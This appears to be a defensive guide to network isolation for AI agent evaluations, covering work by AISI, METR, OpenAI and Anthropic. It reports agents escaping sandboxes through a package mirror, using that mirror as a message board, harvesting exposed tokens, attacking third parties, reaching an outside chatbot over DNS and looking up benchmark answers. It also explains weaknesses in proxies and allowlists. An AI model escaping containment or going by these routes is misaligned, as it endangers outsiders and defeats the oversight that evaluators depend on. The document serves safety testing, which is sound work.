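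METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, is built on Inspect and handles part of this decision through two isolation levels, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container and the task's own files set what it can reach, so a tester who runs someone else's benchmark also adopts its author's network policy. At "strict", the code runs without special privileges on a hardened system, and whoever configures the whole set of evaluations decides what it can reach. If a task is set to use the internet and that person has not granted access, Hawk will not start it. METR recommends "strict" for every evaluation that can run that way.

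AISI helped its US counterpart, CAISI, adopt the toolkit's sandboxes, so the two governments' testers share some software. CAISI is part of NIST, whose approach to testing AI ties each measurement to the context of use, according to *AI Sandboxes* (2026). That is a reason to settle the test's question before choosing a sandbox. After its July incident, AISI pointed organisations to advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on preparing for AI with stronger hacking skills. That advice is for the people an agent might attack, so it doesn't cover how to set up a test range.

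### AISI's own practice in July 2026

AISI's guidelines recommend tailoring the sandbox to the evaluation. Its July range did well on host isolation, since the agents ran in virtual machines and none tried to break out. The problem was network isolation, because AISI's cyber testing allowed open internet access as standard, while all its other evaluations had fine-grained network controls. As a result, AISI applied its loosest network rules to agents that had orders to attack and no cyber classifiers.

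AISI used a standard setting for the sake of realism, but that is nearly the opposite of deciding case by case. The toolkit's announcement may also have drawn attention away from the risk to outside systems. In it, AISI called accidental damage to infrastructure the main current concern and mentioned research into defences against models that attack their sandboxes. In July the agents targeted third parties instead of AISI's infrastructure. The protocol's network axis already covered outside systems, so AISI's method allowed for this risk.

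### Substitutes for the open internet

When a task needs something from outside, the tester can often supply it without an open connection.

| Substitute | What the agent keeps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Live access to named sites | Sending data to those sites; finding answers on them |
| Package mirror | Software installation | Flaws in the mirror; its own connection; messages between runs if agents can write to it |
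| Cached copy of the web | Reading web pages | Missing or outdated pages; live requests, if the cache also fetches on demand |
| Simulated services | The chance to post, email or attack without real effects | Unrealistic responses, which the agent may notice |
| Supervised live access | Almost everything | Whatever the supervisor misses or stops too late |

An allowlist is much safer if it restricts what the agent can do at each address. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a proxy that normally limits a strict sandbox to fetching data from named sites. It makes an exception for large code hosts, so an agent can copy a repository but can't submit changes. METR warns that the agent can still put data in the web address, and that some sites take action when simply fetched. If the tester forgets one of the hosts that a download uses, the agent's connections fail but METR's software reports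 no error, so the agent's score can drop without anyone noticing.

Anthropic warns that its default proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach sites that aren't on the allowlist.

A package mirror preserves less, since it offers only software. Agents got out through OpenAI's mirror, Artifactory, because it fetched packages from the internet on demand, and they used it as a message board because they could write to it. A tester could avoid both problems by filling the mirror beforehand, disconnecting it and making it read-only. The agent then couldn't install anything the tester hadn't thought to include, which is a real handicap on a long hacking task.

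A service called a cache may still provide live internet access, so testers need to check what it allows. OpenAI gave some research workloads access to internet content through a centrally controlled service called WebCache. In May 2026, agents in a training run used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's exposed login tokens, and then set up a relay to other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Because WebCache could forward such requests, it was a live connection with restrictions. A store of pages saved before the test would not have allowed this, and would also have given every run the same pages.

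Testers can simulate services by running real software, such as a private code host, on a closed network, or by having a language model invent the responses. Anthropic used the second method to test a model it had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating. That model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, but nobody was at risk. Invented responses suit tests of behaviour, but they are poor for measuring skill, because the simulator may report that an attack worked when it would have failed on a real machine. Agents can also recognise that the responses are invented, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's simulated challenges. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that researchers call both kinds of simulation a "sandbox", although a language-model simulator may involve no isolation.

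Supervised live access preserves more of the test than any other policy. METR lets a person approve or reject tool calls and end a run that goes out of scope. But reviewing every action takes a lot of work. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its malicious package, so a hundred runs of that length would need 140,000 decisions. A practical version of this policy would require approval only when a request leaves the range.

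Supervision can distort the test as well. In one of METR's setups, a proxy logs every connection from the sandbox to the open internet but accepts each one before reaching the destination. An agent that scans an outside machine therefore sees every port as open.

None of these arrangements covers a web-search tool that runs on the model provider's servers. METR advises testers to treat such a tool as network access and leave it off in high-risk tests, unless the test is about the tool. Some installations of Hawk can reject requests that use the tool. The error message omits the isolation level because the model under test might read it.

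### Controls adopted after the incidents

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic announced changes after the events of July. The table gives the status of those changes as the organisations described it in August 2026.

| | In place | Promised or under way |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation | Fine-grained network controls in cyber ranges; live monitoring that can flag or block actions; more checks that tasks are solvable |
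| OpenAI | Virtual machines and two independent network layers for high-risk code; a pause if staff can't clear a top-severity alert within 30 minutes | Tighter outbound access across research clusters; isolation or replacement of shared services; tools to find and stop every run of a given type |
| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks escape attempts in internal hacking tests; wider transcript monitoring; rules for outside testers | More attempts to break its own virtual machines; repair of known misconfigurations; controls against staff accidentally running less protected agents |

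These are the organisations' own accounts, and some items don't fit clearly in one column. OpenAI lists several items under "Changes made" that it then describes as still in development. One is the tool for stopping runs across the company, which the 30-minute rule may well depend on. In July, it took hours to stop the first runs.

The controls also act at different speeds. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they then have another 30 minutes to decide whether the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone meets these deadlines. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. Anthropic's classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This contains the agent far better, but the tester loses a run with each false alarm.

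Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. A monitor that knows the test's scope must watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it detects a violation. Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as factual claims, such as the false one in Irregular's prompts.

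Anthropic resumed outside testing with these rules in place and says it follows them internally. The rules require work that existing platforms don't do automatically. For example, METR says Hawk does not yet try to escape its own sandbox before a run or validate the settings for a hacking test. METR tells users to read the final list of permitted addresses themselves.

### Three tests, one procedure

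A tester can combine this advice into six steps: state the question, list the access it requires, identify the worst action the policy would permit, choose the enforcement, probe the setup, and decide what will stop a run. When identifying the worst action, the tester should assume the agent is uncooperative. AISI now recommends designing evaluations assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. The three tests below are invented examples.

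| Step | Coding benchmark | Closed capture-the-flag task | Range that needs outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent do ordinary programming work? | Can it break into this target unaided? | How far does it get with tools from the internet? |
| Access needed | Package registries | The target | The range and tool downloads |
| Worst permitted action | Sending data out through a registry | Using the target to attack the host | Leaking data or finding the solution; with live access, attacking a stranger |
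| Enforcement | Read-only allowlist | No internet; virtual machines | Separate rules for attacks and downloads, at two network layers |
| Probes before the run | Replay known solutions; request a forbidden address | Attempt an escape; solve the task | Attempt an upload from every machine; solve the range |
| Stopping rule | An escape attempt | Any outside connection, or a dead target | First action outside the scope |

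In the coding benchmark, the main threat to the result is the agent looking up the answers, as Kimi K3 did on GitHub, so the tester can leave code hosts off the allowlist. If a task needs a particular repository, the tester can use METR's request rules to allow copying from one organisation's repositories and block the rest of the site. The tester can then replay the known solutions to find which tasks the policy has made harder or impossible.

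Denials alone shouldn't stop a coding run, but an attempt to leave the sandbox should. The tester should also discard any trial in which the agent obtained the answer key, even if every verdict was "allow".

METR says most tasks run unchanged at "strict", but browsers that build their own sandbox can fail there. None of METR's hardened systems can give a task access to a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel. If that task also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approvals, or else using a dedicated machine.

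The closed capture-the-flag task needs no outside connection if the tester installs the hacking tools beforehand. The agent and its target can share an isolated network, while the scoring program runs in a container with no network, so the agent can't attack the program to get the flag. The block on outside traffic must also cover the target, because the agent is supposed to take it over. The tester must also check that ordinary techniques still work. In one of METR's strict setups, services can exchange only one type of traffic, which isn't enough for a port scan, so a task that needs scanning must use a different setup.

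Probing matters most in this case because the whole design depends on the sandbox containing the model. Advanced models frequently succeeded when AISI asked them to break out of containers with common configuration mistakes. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model look for flaws in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person should watch closely, and ideally the exercise should run inside a second sandbox.

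If an agent in the real test makes any outside connection, the tester should stop every run that uses the same configuration, because the others probably have the same gap. The tester should also quickly check any denied connection, since the task doesn't require outside connections, though an installed program may have attempted it automatically. If the target goes down, the tester should end the run, because in two of Anthropic's incidents the agents went looking elsewhere after losing their target.

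The range with outside tools is the hardest case, and it resembles AISI's July test. If the agents only need to fetch tools, a tester could start by limiting attack traffic to the range and routing downloads through a read-only proxy. A separate firewall should restrict the proxy's connections, so that one flaw in the proxy doesn't put the agents online. The agents may still find a published solution or a message from another agent, so the tester should review what the agents downloaded.

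Before the run, the tester can try to submit a harmless change to their own repository from the sandbox and from each machine in the range. Every attempt should fail. Staff should also practise stopping every run at once. During the test, a monitor configured with the permitted targets should block the first action against any other target and end the run. Waiting for a person to assess the alert would be risky, because a single post or upload may reach somebody immediately.

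If the question requires live internet access, Anthropic's condition for its unreleased models is a sensible minimum. Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. If not, the tester can run the downloads-only version and report the score as what the agent achieved under those limits. The score may understate what the agent could do with full internet access, but that is better than risking harm to people outside the test.

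### Is a sandbox enough for a highly capable agent?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tries to judge between other people's arguments on this question. The events he recounts give some support to both sides.

People who trust sandboxes can point out that many of the failures in 2026 were ordinary mistakes, such as the open connection in Irregular's tests. Green notes that when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it left a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in the server's Linux kernel unpatched. Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. The models had used several misconfigurations but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

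Some products are also slower to update than they need to be. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that makers of isolation software usually have a fix ready when a flaw becomes public through coordinated disclosure, but the products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. Testers can do better by updating promptly. A lack of published vulnerabilities is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. One of the five products relies on isolation software with none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat that software's security as unmeasured because they found no sign that anyone had studied it systematically.

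The strongest evidence on the other side is that OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory that nobody knew about. Installing updates promptly can't fix those, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison excludes attacks that use them. Green also reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI had announced its new network controls the month before but was still putting many of them in place. DNS is easy to overlook because nearly every program uses it. In METR's default setup, a sandbox with no internet access can still reach the local DNS service unless the tester chooses a stricter setting.

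The disagreement is partly about what a sandbox should be enough to establish. *AI Sandboxes* says that isolation mechanisms can establish a claim about isolation, but that other claims need further evidence. A sealed environment can keep a test from reaching outsiders, but it can't show that the agent would respect a boundary it could cross. Anthropic likewise says that containment and monitoring do not address why a model took a dangerous action. If the tester grants live access, the agent can do harm without escaping, so the strength of the sandbox hardly matters.

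For closed tests, OpenAI's new approach seems right. It assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised, including through an unknown flaw, and adds independent layers of defense so that one failure doesn't let the model escape. This makes escape less likely, but nobody can calculate how much less likely if the model is better at finding flaws than the people who built the layers. Today's model failing to escape in a test is also weak evidence that its successor would fail.

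Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that in everyday use, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. The same policy can therefore be reasonable for one model and too loose for the next, as AISI found with its open internet access. Each approval should name the model it covers, so that a new model requires a new decision.
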